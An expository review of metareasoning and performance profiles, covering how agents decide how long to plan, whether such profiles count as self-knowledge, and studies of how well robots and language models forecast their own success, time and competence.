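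Hutter and colleagues evaluated their new models on 11 algorithms and 35 distributions of problems, and the models predicted running times substantially better than earlier ones. The same methods can predict the quality an algorithm reaches in a fixed time, and Hutter and colleagues note that the methods could in principle be used to control anytime algorithms.

The best-known application is SATzilla, which chooses among seven SAT solvers. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (2015) describes how SATzilla calculates a problem's features, predicts each solver's running time and runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. It won numerous medals at the 2007 SAT Competition. The approach is worthwhile only if calculating the features is easier than solving the problem.

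SATzilla can tolerate some errors that would mislead the agent in the opening example. If it predicted half the true runtime for every solver, it would still choose the same one, because its choice depends only on the order of the predictions. An agent that compares a task with a guaranteed 0.55 needs the predicted value itself to be accurate.

### Controllers that learn how long to plan

In *Stop! Planner Time* (2024), Budd and colleagues combined their contextual profiles with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, the policy decides whether to keep planning or start acting, and it also adjusts the planner's settings.

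Several methods from 2026 have no explicit profile. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to control a planner in video games that don't pause while it computes. The network chooses whether to plan for one, two, three or four frames. Until the plan is ready, a fast policy that doesn't search ahead keeps playing. The planner runs the same number of simulations per frame whatever the choice, so the network can't gain by using more computation overall.

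In Tetris, the network scored 45.6 on average, compared with 27.6 for the best fixed planning time. In Pac-Man and Snake, the gains were about 10%. The Tetris network chose the shortest planning time almost only when the board was nearly empty. It planned longer on crowded boards, where a badly placed piece does more harm.

*Learning Robot Metareasoning* (Magnino, Marino and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for robots. A robot follows its current plan without new feedback while it computes the next one, so longer planning delays its reactions. In simulated navigation among moving obstacles, the learned policy succeeded in 98% of 300 episodes. No fixed planning time suited all three courses. The shortest succeeded in every episode on one course but in only 12% on another, where the robot had to find its way around a wall.

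The policy's inputs included statistics from the planner's latest search, such as how soon the simulated paths ran into trouble and how far objects had strayed from their predicted positions. Success fell to 86% without these statistics and was 74% when they were the only inputs. Statistics about how the planner is doing therefore add information that the robot's position and current plan don't provide.

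In another task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block onto a target, and the learned policy chose the same planning time at every step. The simulation had no disturbances and the planner's model of it was perfect, so there was little reason to vary the planning time. The policy performed exactly as well as the best fixed time, which a designer could have found without reinforcement learning by trying ten fixed times.

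Learning a controller still requires measuring in advance. Magnino and colleagues trained their navigation policy on about 5 million decisions, far more than the thousand or so runs that a profile often needs. The policy also depends on the problems and the planner used in training. Muppidi and colleagues kept the planner fixed while training the network and found that the choice of planner substantially affected the results.

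*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) addresses the problem of components that change. Its controller chooses between a fast reactive policy and a slower planner. The reactive policy consists of four neural networks trained on a limited set of tasks, and the controller receives a measure of the uncertainty in their combined output. High uncertainty suggests that the situation is unfamiliar and planning would be safer. With a simulated robot arm, the controller took an average of 12 units of time to plan and reach the goal, compared with 30 for the best fixed strategy. Across all five environments, removing the uncertainty measure raised the average time from 24 to 37 units.

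Labiosa and Hanna then let the reactive policy learn from the planner's actions. As the policy improved, its uncertainty fell and the controller used it more, until the controller stopped calling the planner. A stored profile of the reactive policy would have become outdated. But the controller was still training too, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fully trained controller would have responded to the change. They also didn't test what happens when the reactive policy gets worse.

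### The cost of deciding how long to think

All of these methods use some computation to decide how much computation to use. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the agent would do otherwise. On the curve with λ = 1, an agent that always ran for 4 seconds would get 0.582, instead of the 0.670 it would get by stopping at the best time. Since each second subtracts 0.1, finding that time would be worthwhile if it took less than 0.88 seconds. An agent that always ran for 2 seconds would already get 0.665, so the calculation would have to take less than about 0.05 seconds.

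Deciding how long to spend on this calculation would take time too, which is the regress that Horvitz had noticed. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, offer a way to stop the regress. They divide the total time into three parts:

t = t_e + t_m + t_mm

Here t_e is the time spent solving the problem, t_m is the time spent finding a better way to solve it, and t_mm is the time spent deciding how to divide t between the other two. The models are chosen to be simple enough to solve with a formula. The agent only has to put a few numbers into the formula, so t_mm is constant and close to zero, and the agent doesn't need to deliberate about it.

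Suppose an agent needs an answer of quality 0.9 from an algorithm with the profile 1 − e^(−kt), and k is 0.1 per second. Running the algorithm immediately takes 23.0 seconds. Suppose also that each second of preparation, such as reformulating the problem, raises k by 0.1. The agent should keep preparing as long as another second saves more than a second of running time. In Horvitz and Breese's model, that means preparing for 3.8 seconds and running for 4.8, a total of 8.6 seconds plus t_mm. Preparing for 10 seconds would raise the 8.6 to 12.1. If k were already 1, the algorithm would need only 2.3 seconds and the agent shouldn't prepare at all.

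Muppidi and colleagues face the same regress, which they call the "paradox of planning-about-planning". It is a practical problem in their games because the game continues while the agent decides how long to plan. They too solve it by making the top-level decision very fast. One pass through the small network takes far less time than the planner's search, so the delay is negligible.

Both solutions end the regress at run time by doing the difficult work earlier. Somebody still has to decide how long to train the network, or measure how much preparation speeds up the algorithm. Horvitz and Breese's formula depends on that measurement, which is in effect a profile of the metareasoning itself and can also be wrong.

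If each second of preparation actually raises k by only 0.01, the agent in the example will still prepare for 3.8 seconds, and the whole job will take 20.5 seconds. The agent's division of time is close to optimal, since the best possible division would take 20.3 seconds. But the agent expected to finish in 8.6 seconds, and if it accepted the job with a 10-second deadline, it will miss that deadline.

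## Whether a profile counts as knowledge of oneself

An agent that misses a deadline because its profile was too optimistic resembles a person who overestimates their own ability. The comparison suggests that a profile is a kind of self-knowledge. A simple argument for this has three premises:

1. The profile represents how well the agent's own procedures work.
2. The profile can be true or false, and someone can check it.
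3. The agent consults the profile, so changing the profile changes what the agent does.

The agent therefore has an explicit model of its own capabilities, meaning that it stores the model separately from the procedures the model describes, so someone could correct the model without changing the procedures.

Horvitz had a similar aim in 1987, when he proposed including "knowledge about the reasoner in the reasoning problem". He began with a diagram of a medical decision that linked the patient's condition, the evidence and the possible diagnoses. He then added the delay, the deadline and the choice of how to compute, so that a program could weigh facts about its own reasoning alongside facts about the patient. In *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (1990), he calls such models "autoepistemic" because they represent knowledge about problem solving as well as about the world.

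The argument's conclusion is only that the agent has a model of its own capabilities, which can be wrong. Someone who is mistaken about how well they sing still has an opinion of their singing. To count as knowledge, a profile also has to be accurate, and not just by luck.

### Whether the profile is about the agent

The hypothetical route planner's table of average qualities does not identify the planner as the agent's own. A customer comparing route planners could use the same table without learning anything about themselves. Similarly, a runner could study a list of race times without realising that they were hers.

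The best reply is that the agent's use of the profile connects the profile to the agent. A car's fuel gauge doesn't need a label identifying the car, because it is connected to that car's tank and the driver uses it to decide when to refuel. In the same way, the meta level uses the profile to decide when to stop the planner it is running. In *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, Schut and Wooldridge include this connection in their definition of metareasoning, which concerns the execution of other computational processes "within the same agent".

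This reply works, but it shows only that the agent has a model of a procedure that is in fact its own. The agent needs no concept of itself to use that model, and unless it checks its results, it won't notice if someone has connected the table to the wrong planner.

Researchers also disagree about what belongs to the agent. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) defines the agent as the algorithms, models and data, and treats the hardware as part of its context. Horvitz instead lists hardware among the facts about an agent that determine how much time a method needs. A profile measured in seconds describes both an algorithm and a processor, so under the first definition it is partly about the agent's context.

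### Tasks without a profile

Boddy and Dean's robot courier has profiles for ordering its stops and planning its paths, but they don't cover whether it can climb stairs. Someone who wants to know what the robot can do may need to know that too.

An incomplete model of an agent's capabilities is still a model, and leaving some out doesn't make it false. If the agent has a list of its procedures, it can also learn something from what is missing. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this kind of self-assessment on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. When a person asked whether it could dance, the robot searched its stored actions, found one for dancing, listed the steps and gave its probability of success as 0.9. If the search finds no way to achieve a goal, the robot treats the goal as unachievable. That conclusion is only as reliable as the list, and it can be wrong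 if the robot could have invented a new method or asked for help.

For a new action made of familiar steps, the robot multiplies the steps' success probabilities. Seven steps that each succeed 95% of the time would give about 0.70, if a failure at one step doesn't make failures at the others more likely. For an unfamiliar action that has no smaller steps, the robot assumes 0.5. This number looks the same as a success rate of 0.5 measured over a hundred attempts, but it isn't based on any evidence.

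An agent can avoid this confusion by recording what it doesn't know. In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) generate a text file that describes a robot's body, controls and software functions, and marks facts as unknown when nobody can establish them. Their robot's gripper can signal that it completed a movement, but it has no sensor to detect whether it is still holding the object. A completed movement therefore doesn't show that the robot can keep hold of an object, and the file lists that ability as unknown.

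### Who has the knowledge

An agent's profile can be knowledge of itself even though its designers usually measure it, since people often learn about themselves from others. Someone who hears from an optician that she is colour-blind knows it, even though she didn't design or score the test. She can use the information in situations the optician never mentioned, for example by asking for help when matching two paints.

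An agent can use a profile in the same flexible way. Suppose its profile is the curve with λ = 1. If each second of delay subtracts 0.1 from its utility, the agent stops after 2.30 seconds. If the penalty rises to 0.3, it stops after 1.20 seconds. If someone changes λ to 0.5 in the profile but doesn't change the algorithm, the agent will run longer at the lower penalty. The designer may still know things the agent doesn't, such as which problems the test runs covered. Without that information, the agent can use the profile but can't tell when to distrust it.

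Suppose an engineer calculates the 2.30 seconds from the profile and programs it into the agent as a fixed time limit. As long as the penalty stays at 0.1, this agent stops at the same moment as the one with the profile. But the limit is an instruction rather than a prediction. The same limit would be right for an algorithm with λ = 2 and a penalty of 0.02, so nobody could work out from the limit alone how good the answer will be. The agent therefore can't use it to judge whether a job is worth accepting, and only the engineer has a model of the agent's capabilities.

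A designer calculates Hansen and Zilberstein's policy tables from a profile. An agent that stores only a table's instructions can respond to how the run is going, but it has no prediction of its own performance. By the argument above, it therefore has no explicit model of its capabilities, much like an agent with a fixed limit.

### Acting well without a self-model

An agent without a self-model may still behave very well. Zilberstein divides computational approaches to bounded rationality, or decision-making with limited time and computing power, into three classes:

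- Approximate reasoning replaces an exact method with a cheaper one that should be good enough.
- Optimal metareasoning uses a meta level to make the best use of a given set of object-level computations.
- Bounded optimality looks for the program that performs best on a given machine in a given environment.

Only optimal metareasoning relies significantly on reasoning about one's own computations.

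Russell and Subramanian defend bounded optimality in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They judge an agent first by what it does, "not necessarily what it thinks". They argue that full optimisation at the meta level is seldom useful because it takes time and is often harder than the original problem. Designers control programs rather than individual thoughts, so they should compare whole programs, including any time each one spends on metareasoning.

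A small calculation supports this view. Suppose delay subtracts 0.1 per second in half of an agent's tasks and 0.3 in the other half, and the agent can tell which kind of task it has. The algorithm again has λ = 1.

| Program | Average utility |
|---|---|
| The best single time limit | 0.478 |
| A profile, with 0.05 s spent calculating each stopping time | 0.494 |
| Two stored limits, 2.30 s and 1.20 s | 0.504 |

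The program with two stored limits does best, and it contains no model of the algorithm. Whenever designers can list the situations in advance, they can store the right instructions so that the agent doesn't have to calculate them.

An explicit profile is more useful when designers can't list in advance the offers an agent will receive. An agent with a profile can compare its task with any alternative someone offers it, while stored instructions cover only the offers a designer thought of. If someone replaces the algorithm, the agent needs one new curve instead of a new set of instructions. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality doesn't require a profile, but the best program for a varied environment may well contain one.

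### Borrowed profiles

Suppose an engineer measured the profile on a computer twice as fast as the agent's. The measured curve has λ = 1, but on the agent's computer λ is 0.5. The profile correctly describes the algorithm on the faster machine, but the agent uses it to predict its own results, so it is a false model of the agent. Counting steps instead of seconds would only move the error to the agent's estimate of its own speed. Israelsen and colleagues would class an error about speed as one about the agent's context, but the agent would still miss the same deadlines.

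An agent can also receive a profile that someone measured on another agent. If two delivery vehicles have the same software, processor and kind of route, one vehicle's profile should be accurate for the other. If someone has checked that the vehicles match, there is little reason to deny that the second vehicle's profile is knowledge. Without that check, the profile might be right only by luck. A patient who receives someone else's blood-pressure reading by mistake doesn't know her own blood pressure, even if the two happen to be the same. Robots often differ, and Guarino and colleagues point out that a plan that is reasonable for one robot may fail on another.

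An agent that updates a profile from its own runs has a better claim to self-knowledge, because the evidence comes from its own performance. After the Nao danced successfully, it raised its stated probability of success from 0.9 to 0.91667. One success would produce this change if the original 0.9 counted as much as five earlier attempts. But someone chose the 0.9 rather than measuring it, so most of the new figure still rests on that choice. Frasca and colleagues also note that the robot records success regardless of its surroundings. It would have a single probability for picking up an object, whether the table was clear or cluttered.

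### Robots that assess their own competence

Solution quality after a given time is only part of what a robot needs to know about itself. Israelsen and colleagues use the example of a doughnut delivery truck that must avoid a motorcycle gang. Roadside sensors help it estimate where the gang is. The truck's planner might find an excellent route on the available information and still lose the doughnuts because bad weather has affected the sensors. Their framework for what they call machine self-confidence therefore has five factors:

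- the expected outcome of the task
- the quality of the planning algorithm
- the quality of the agent's model and data
- the match between the agent's goals and the user's intent
- past experience

A performance profile mainly concerns the planning algorithm, which is one of five factors Israelsen and colleagues consider. They worked out detailed methods for that factor and for the expected outcome, but describe the other three as much harder to compute.

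*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020), by Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, describes robots that learn where they need human help. A simulated delivery robot must get through doors and over crosswalks on a campus. For each action, it can hand control to a person, ask for approval first, act under supervision or act alone. It learns from people's approvals, refusals and interventions, and must ask permission before trying a level of autonomy it isn't yet allowed to use.

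When the robot repeated one delivery many times, it at first asked for approval for 46% of its actions and performed 42% alone. By the 150th delivery, it performed 87.5% alone and handed over the rest. It needed only about 275 pieces of feedback, all from help people were giving anyway.

The robot uses this model to decide what to do, but the model doesn't quite represent the robot's own ability. Basich and colleagues define competence as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, given how the human will respond. If a supervisor wrongly believes that the robot can't cross a busy road, the robot's competence there is low however well it can navigate. They also describe a robot that can open push doors but not pull doors, and can't tell them apart. A supervisor who correctly approves only the push doors will seem to the robot to be answering at random, so it may settle on asking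 for help at both, having learned how to work with its supervisor but not which doors it can open.

Other robots report their expected performance to people. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) found that people working with a robot had fewer task failures when it reported an assessment beforehand. The paper also warns that such assessments can quickly become outdated in longer or more complex tasks. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) addresses this by having the robot compare its observations with its model's predictions during the task. If a statistical test shows that they differ too much, the robot reassesses its chances of success.

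Guarino and colleagues tested whether a self-description changes what an agent achieves. They asked a language-model agent to write a program that would make a simulated robot pick up a drink can and put it on a sofa. With a file describing the robot's parts and physical limits, the agent produced a working program in 50 minutes, and 4 of its 10 attempts to grasp the can succeeded. Without the file, it had to discover some of those limits by trial and error, failed all 19 attempts, and ran out of time after 110 minutes. They report only one run under each condition, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The result supports the premise that agents act on such descriptions, but unlike a performance profile, this one doesn't predict how good an answer will be after a given time.

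### Four questions about a self-prediction

These cases suggest four questions about any prediction of an agent's own performance: what does it predict, which problems does it cover, what resource does the predicted performance depend on, and does the prediction guide what the agent does?

| | What it predicts | Over which problems | Resource | Guides action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner's profile | Quality of the route | Requests like the recorded ones | Seconds | Yes, it sets the stopping time |
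| Nao's probability of dancing | Success | Any attempt, whatever the surroundings | None | Not in the demonstration, where the robot only reported it |
| Delivery robot's competence model | The supervisor's response | Doors and crosswalks on the campus | None | Yes, it sets the level of autonomy |
| Fixed time limit | Nothing | – | – | Yes |

The same questions apply when a language model estimates, before attempting a task, how likely it is to succeed. Suppose a model solves half of some set of tasks with a reasoning budget of 1,000 tokens and 90% of them with 10,000. If it forecasts a 0.7 chance of success on each task without reference to a budget, the forecast is too high for the small budget and too low for the large one. A program couldn't use it to choose between the two budgets.

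## How well language models forecast their own success

Someone can ask a language model to estimate its chance of success before it attempts a task, or the chance that its answer is right after it finishes. Only the first estimate is comparable to a performance profile, because a profile predicts the result of computation that hasn't happened yet. Confidence in a finished answer is more like the quality measurement a monitor makes during a run.

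When attempts are expensive, it matters whether a model forecasts its success before or after trying. Suppose a programming job pays $20 if the program works, an attempt costs $5 in computing, and the model has a 10% chance of success. The expected payment is $2, so an accurate forecast beforehand saves $3 on average by showing that the job should be declined. The same estimate made afterwards may stop someone from using a bad program, but the $5 has already been spent.

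If a model solves the whole task in its written reasoning before it states a forecast, it is judging a finished answer rather than forecasting its success. Researchers avoid this by turning off the written reasoning or by choosing tasks too long to solve that way.

For questions with short answers, language models tend to estimate their success slightly better after answering than before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two estimates on 1,800 questions per subject area and finds that confidence after answering is usually better calibrated and more predictive. The gains are modest except in mathematics, where working through a problem shows how hard it is. This advantage may disappear on long programming tasks.

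### Forecasts before an attempt

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on forecasts of this kind. The first used 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each prompt contained a task, an instruction not to solve it, and a warning that failing it later would be a very costly mistake. The model had to reply with only a percentage, its estimated chance of solving the task. It attempted the task in a separate trial.

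Every model overestimated its success rate, but most discriminated better than chance between tasks they could and could not solve. Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by their scores on general benchmarks. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as these scores rose, and discrimination seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models, so their improvement started from a low level.

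*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested similar forecasts on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. The study covered GLM-5.2, a large model, and Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model forecast its success five times from the task description alone, and the researchers averaged the five forecasts. The model then attempted each task up to 32 times, so the researchers could compare its forecast with its success rate on that task instead of a single pass or fail.

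The table gives average forecasts and success rates on the 100 tasks of TBLite and the 89 harder tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| | TBLite forecast | TBLite success | Terminal-Bench forecast | Terminal-Bench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

On TBLite, the models' forecasts differ by only 9 points, while their success rates differ by 31. The large model makes the highest forecasts, and it is less overconfident mainly because it solves more tasks. On one task, involving a server with token authentication, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The forecasts differed more on another task, where Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times.

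Suvarna and colleagues also calculated Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, so they would have done better by always forecasting 0.5.

Even GLM-5.2 would have scored slightly better, at about 0.20, if it had forecast its average success rate of 0.73 for every task. Its optimism hurt its score more than its ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones helped. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody knew the 0.73 in advance, but a record of attempts on similar tasks could have supplied a figure close to it.

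### Difficulty and overconfidence

All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in 11 models' confidence in their finished answers. Overall, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were most overconfident on hard logic questions, and nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

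To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual lifespan. Official life tables gave the true probabilities. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was about 10%.

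The effect can occur without any tendency towards optimism. A forecaster that predicts a 0.7 chance of success on every task will be overconfident by 0.4 on tasks it solves 30% of the time and underconfident by 0.2 on tasks it solves 90% of the time. A forecaster that adjusts too little for difficulty will show the same pattern with smaller errors. An overconfidence figure therefore applies only to a given model on a given set of tasks, much as a profile is valid only for its reference distribution. A newer model could become less overconfident on an old benchmark just by solving more of it.

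### Nine contracts in a row

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts, each for writing a Python function. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined the contract. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result. It could see the whole history when considering the next contract.

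The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every model had failed. There are 512 ways to arrange solvable and unsolvable tasks in a sequence of nine, and each arrangement appeared once, so half of all the contracts were solvable. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and were tested on a slightly adjusted set.

If a model accepts a fraction a of the solvable contracts and a fraction b of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is (a − b)/2 dollars. Accepting everything or declining everything earns nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable contracts earns $0.50. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones earns $0.20. A model that accepts half of the contracts at random takes on the same number but earns nothing on average.

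The models differed greatly in what they learned. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its offers, and its profit had risen. It hadn't become better at telling the contracts apart, but it had some ability to do so from the start and began to benefit from it when it became more selective.

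The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, mostly because they declined more contracts. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Discrimination improved slightly in most models and got worse in several small ones.

By the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%, even though the prompt described failing an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence. Models get no feedback on contracts they decline, which could partly explain the high forecasts of a selective model. Most of its feedback comes from contracts it judged easy, and its success rate on those can be well above 50%. This can't explain the high forecasts of a model that accepts nearly everything.

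Richer records may improve forecasts more. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a method that shows a model its past tasks, stated confidence and results, along with its comments on what went wrong. However, the method uses these records to judge a solution the model has already produced, not to predict success before an attempt.

### Rational decisions based on wrong forecasts

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated forecasts. Nearly all decisions fitted a rule in which each model accepted contracts with forecasts above a threshold and declined the rest. The threshold could depend on how much money the model had made so far.

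They then worked out what the thresholds implied about each model's attitude to risk. At the threshold p, a rational agent with profit w is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p u(w + 1) + (1 − p) u(w − 1) = u(w)

where u is the utility of a given profit. An agent that cares only about average profit has a threshold of 0.5. If the threshold is 0.8, losing a dollar must reduce utility four times as much as gaining one increases it. Every model was risk-averse at every level of profit. This explains why a small fall in forecasts could cause a large fall in acceptances, since many forecasts were only a little above the threshold.

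Now suppose a model has a threshold of 0.7 and forecasts a 0.85 chance of success on a contract, but its real chance is 0.5. It accepts the contract. The forecast implies an average profit of $0.70, but the true average is zero. The decision follows correctly from a wrong forecast. As with the agent that had the wrong λ, the error does harm by leading the model to accept a contract it should have declined.

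However, "rational" is a weaker description than it may seem. Barkan and colleagues report that every model's utility rose with profit, as a rational agent's should, but the formula guarantees this for any thresholds between 0 and 1. The evidence for rationality is the consistency of the thresholds, but a model that accepted every contract would pass that test trivially. The models also stated the forecast and the decision in the same reply, so some may have chosen a decision to match the forecast they had just written. Still, the result shows that stated forecasts predict the models' decisions, at least when someone asks for both together.

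The experiment is also a limited test of self-knowledge, because every model in the original group could solve the solvable tasks and none could solve the others. A model could therefore choose perfectly by knowing only which tasks are hard for models in general. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that a model's difficulty estimates predict other models' results about as well as its own.

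### Forecasts during a task

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked five OpenAI models and five Anthropic models to make new forecasts as they worked through long tasks. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a short program. After each call, it estimated its chance of succeeding with the calls it had left, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

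The researchers expected the forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with each task, but for most models they didn't. All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their ability to distinguish tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail improved over the first few steps, then fell below its starting level. This happened because they quickly became confident about the tasks they would solve, then slowly became just as confident about the ones they would fail.

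Only four models discriminated significantly better after submitting than after the first tool call. Several Sonnet models recovered much of their discrimination when the final question prompted them to reflect on their work, which suggests they had useful evidence about their progress that was missing from their running forecasts.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with newer models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate copy of the model made each estimate. The copy estimating before the attempt could read the project's files but not change or run anything. The copy estimating afterwards could also read the proposed fix. In a third version, the prompt told the copy to look for bugs in the fix before estimating.

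| | Success rate | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after | Overconfidence after looking for bugs | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 points | 39 points | 26 points | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 points | 55 points | 40 points | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 points | 34 points | 20 points | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

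For all three models, estimates made before the attempt distinguished successes from failures better than estimates made after an ordinary review, although none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimate beforehand was a 45% chance of success, with a warning that the exact name of an internal option would be hard to find. After seeing the fix, the reviewer put the chance at 82%, but the fix failed.

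Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates for good and bad fixes by almost the same amount. A simple numerical correction of the ordinary estimates produced much better calibration. With an AUROC of 0.58, however, most of the corrected estimates would have to be close to the 35% average. They would accurately reflect how often the model succeeds overall, but they would be nearly useless for choosing which fixes to accept.

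Confidence fell during most GPT and Claude attempts. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate. Its estimates fell more on attempts that succeeded (46 points on average) than on attempts that failed (38 points), and the size of GPT's fall had no significant relationship with the outcome. An agent that gave up whenever its confidence fell below 30% would therefore have abandoned many attempts that went on to succeed.

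This decline is the opposite of what Barkan and colleagues saw in the Sonnet models. The tasks were harder, the models were different, and a separate copy of the model was judging unfinished work that it hadn't done itself, so the two studies don't show which difference was responsible. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that confidence fell late in long agent tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. At the end, confidence was still 65%.

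### What the experiments leave open

Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning in their first two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved a short Python task before forecasting. Those results therefore describe models without a capability that people normally use. The third experiment allowed reasoning in four of its ten settings, and the models in those settings forecast no better than the others, and sometimes worse. Nobody has followed Barkan and colleagues' suggestion to repeat the contract experiment on long tasks with reasoning switched on.

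The experiments also rely on models' stated confidence, which may not match whatever guides their decisions, although the contract results suggest that the two are closely related. All the tasks involved programming. None of the experiments varied the computation allowed to see whether the forecasts changed, so they provide no evidence on whether a model could choose its own reasoning budget.

### Forecasts of time by newer models

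A performance profile relates quality to time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked the more recent models GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 to forecast how long they would take on each of 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects. The models did the tasks in separate runs with no time limit.

Sol's forecasts were too long 83% of the time, Astra's 66% and Fable's 63%. The median forecast was 15 minutes for each model, but the median running time was 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable. A typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. An agent that relied on these forecasts would turn down jobs that it had time to finish.

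The forecasts did rise roughly in proportion to the actual times. Sol's were about three times too long on average for both short and long tasks, so someone with a record of its runs could improve them by dividing by three. In an earlier test on rebuilding programs from scratch, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, however long they took. That happened to be close to Opus 4.8's average of 85 minutes, but it was far above GPT-5.5's average of 17.5 minutes. The later test covered a much wider range of tasks, which makes it easier to tell long ones from short ones, so the models may not have improved as much as the comparison suggests.

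Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked several models to score their finished programs. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated its own. Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. This may be the hard-easy effect again, since Opus 5 scored 96.8% on average and had almost no room to overrate itself. On one very large program, Opus 5 and Sol each guessed a score of around 70% but actually scored 7% and 14.5%.

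### Asking about effort and ability

Other self-ratings may predict a model's errors better than its confidence does. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including the effort the task took and their ability to do it. The researchers used each rating to predict which answers were wrong.

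Models' ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as their confidence ratings did. Using the best single rating for each model raised AUROC by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points over confidence alone. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the best rating was chosen after the results were known. Effort worked best on tasks that required reasoning, while confidence and ability did better on tasks that mainly required recalling facts.

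Effort ratings were also less optimistic than confidence. But an effort rating of 7 isn't a probability, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues had to rescale the ratings before comparing them with success rates, and the result depends partly on how they did that.

These ratings came after the answers, so they don't correspond to a profile. In another test on the harder tasks, six models could decline a question before attempting it, and some prompts included an instruction to consider their confidence, effort or ability first. The table shows the percentage of answered questions that each model got right.

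| | Must answer | May decline | Considers confidence | Considers effort | Considers all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

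Considering effort helped Claude a lot but most of the other models very little. A model can also raise its accuracy on answered questions by declining too many, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated a second score that falls when a model skips questions it would have got right. Claude rose from 0.32 to 0.59 on this score when it considered effort, while Gemini never got above 0.07.

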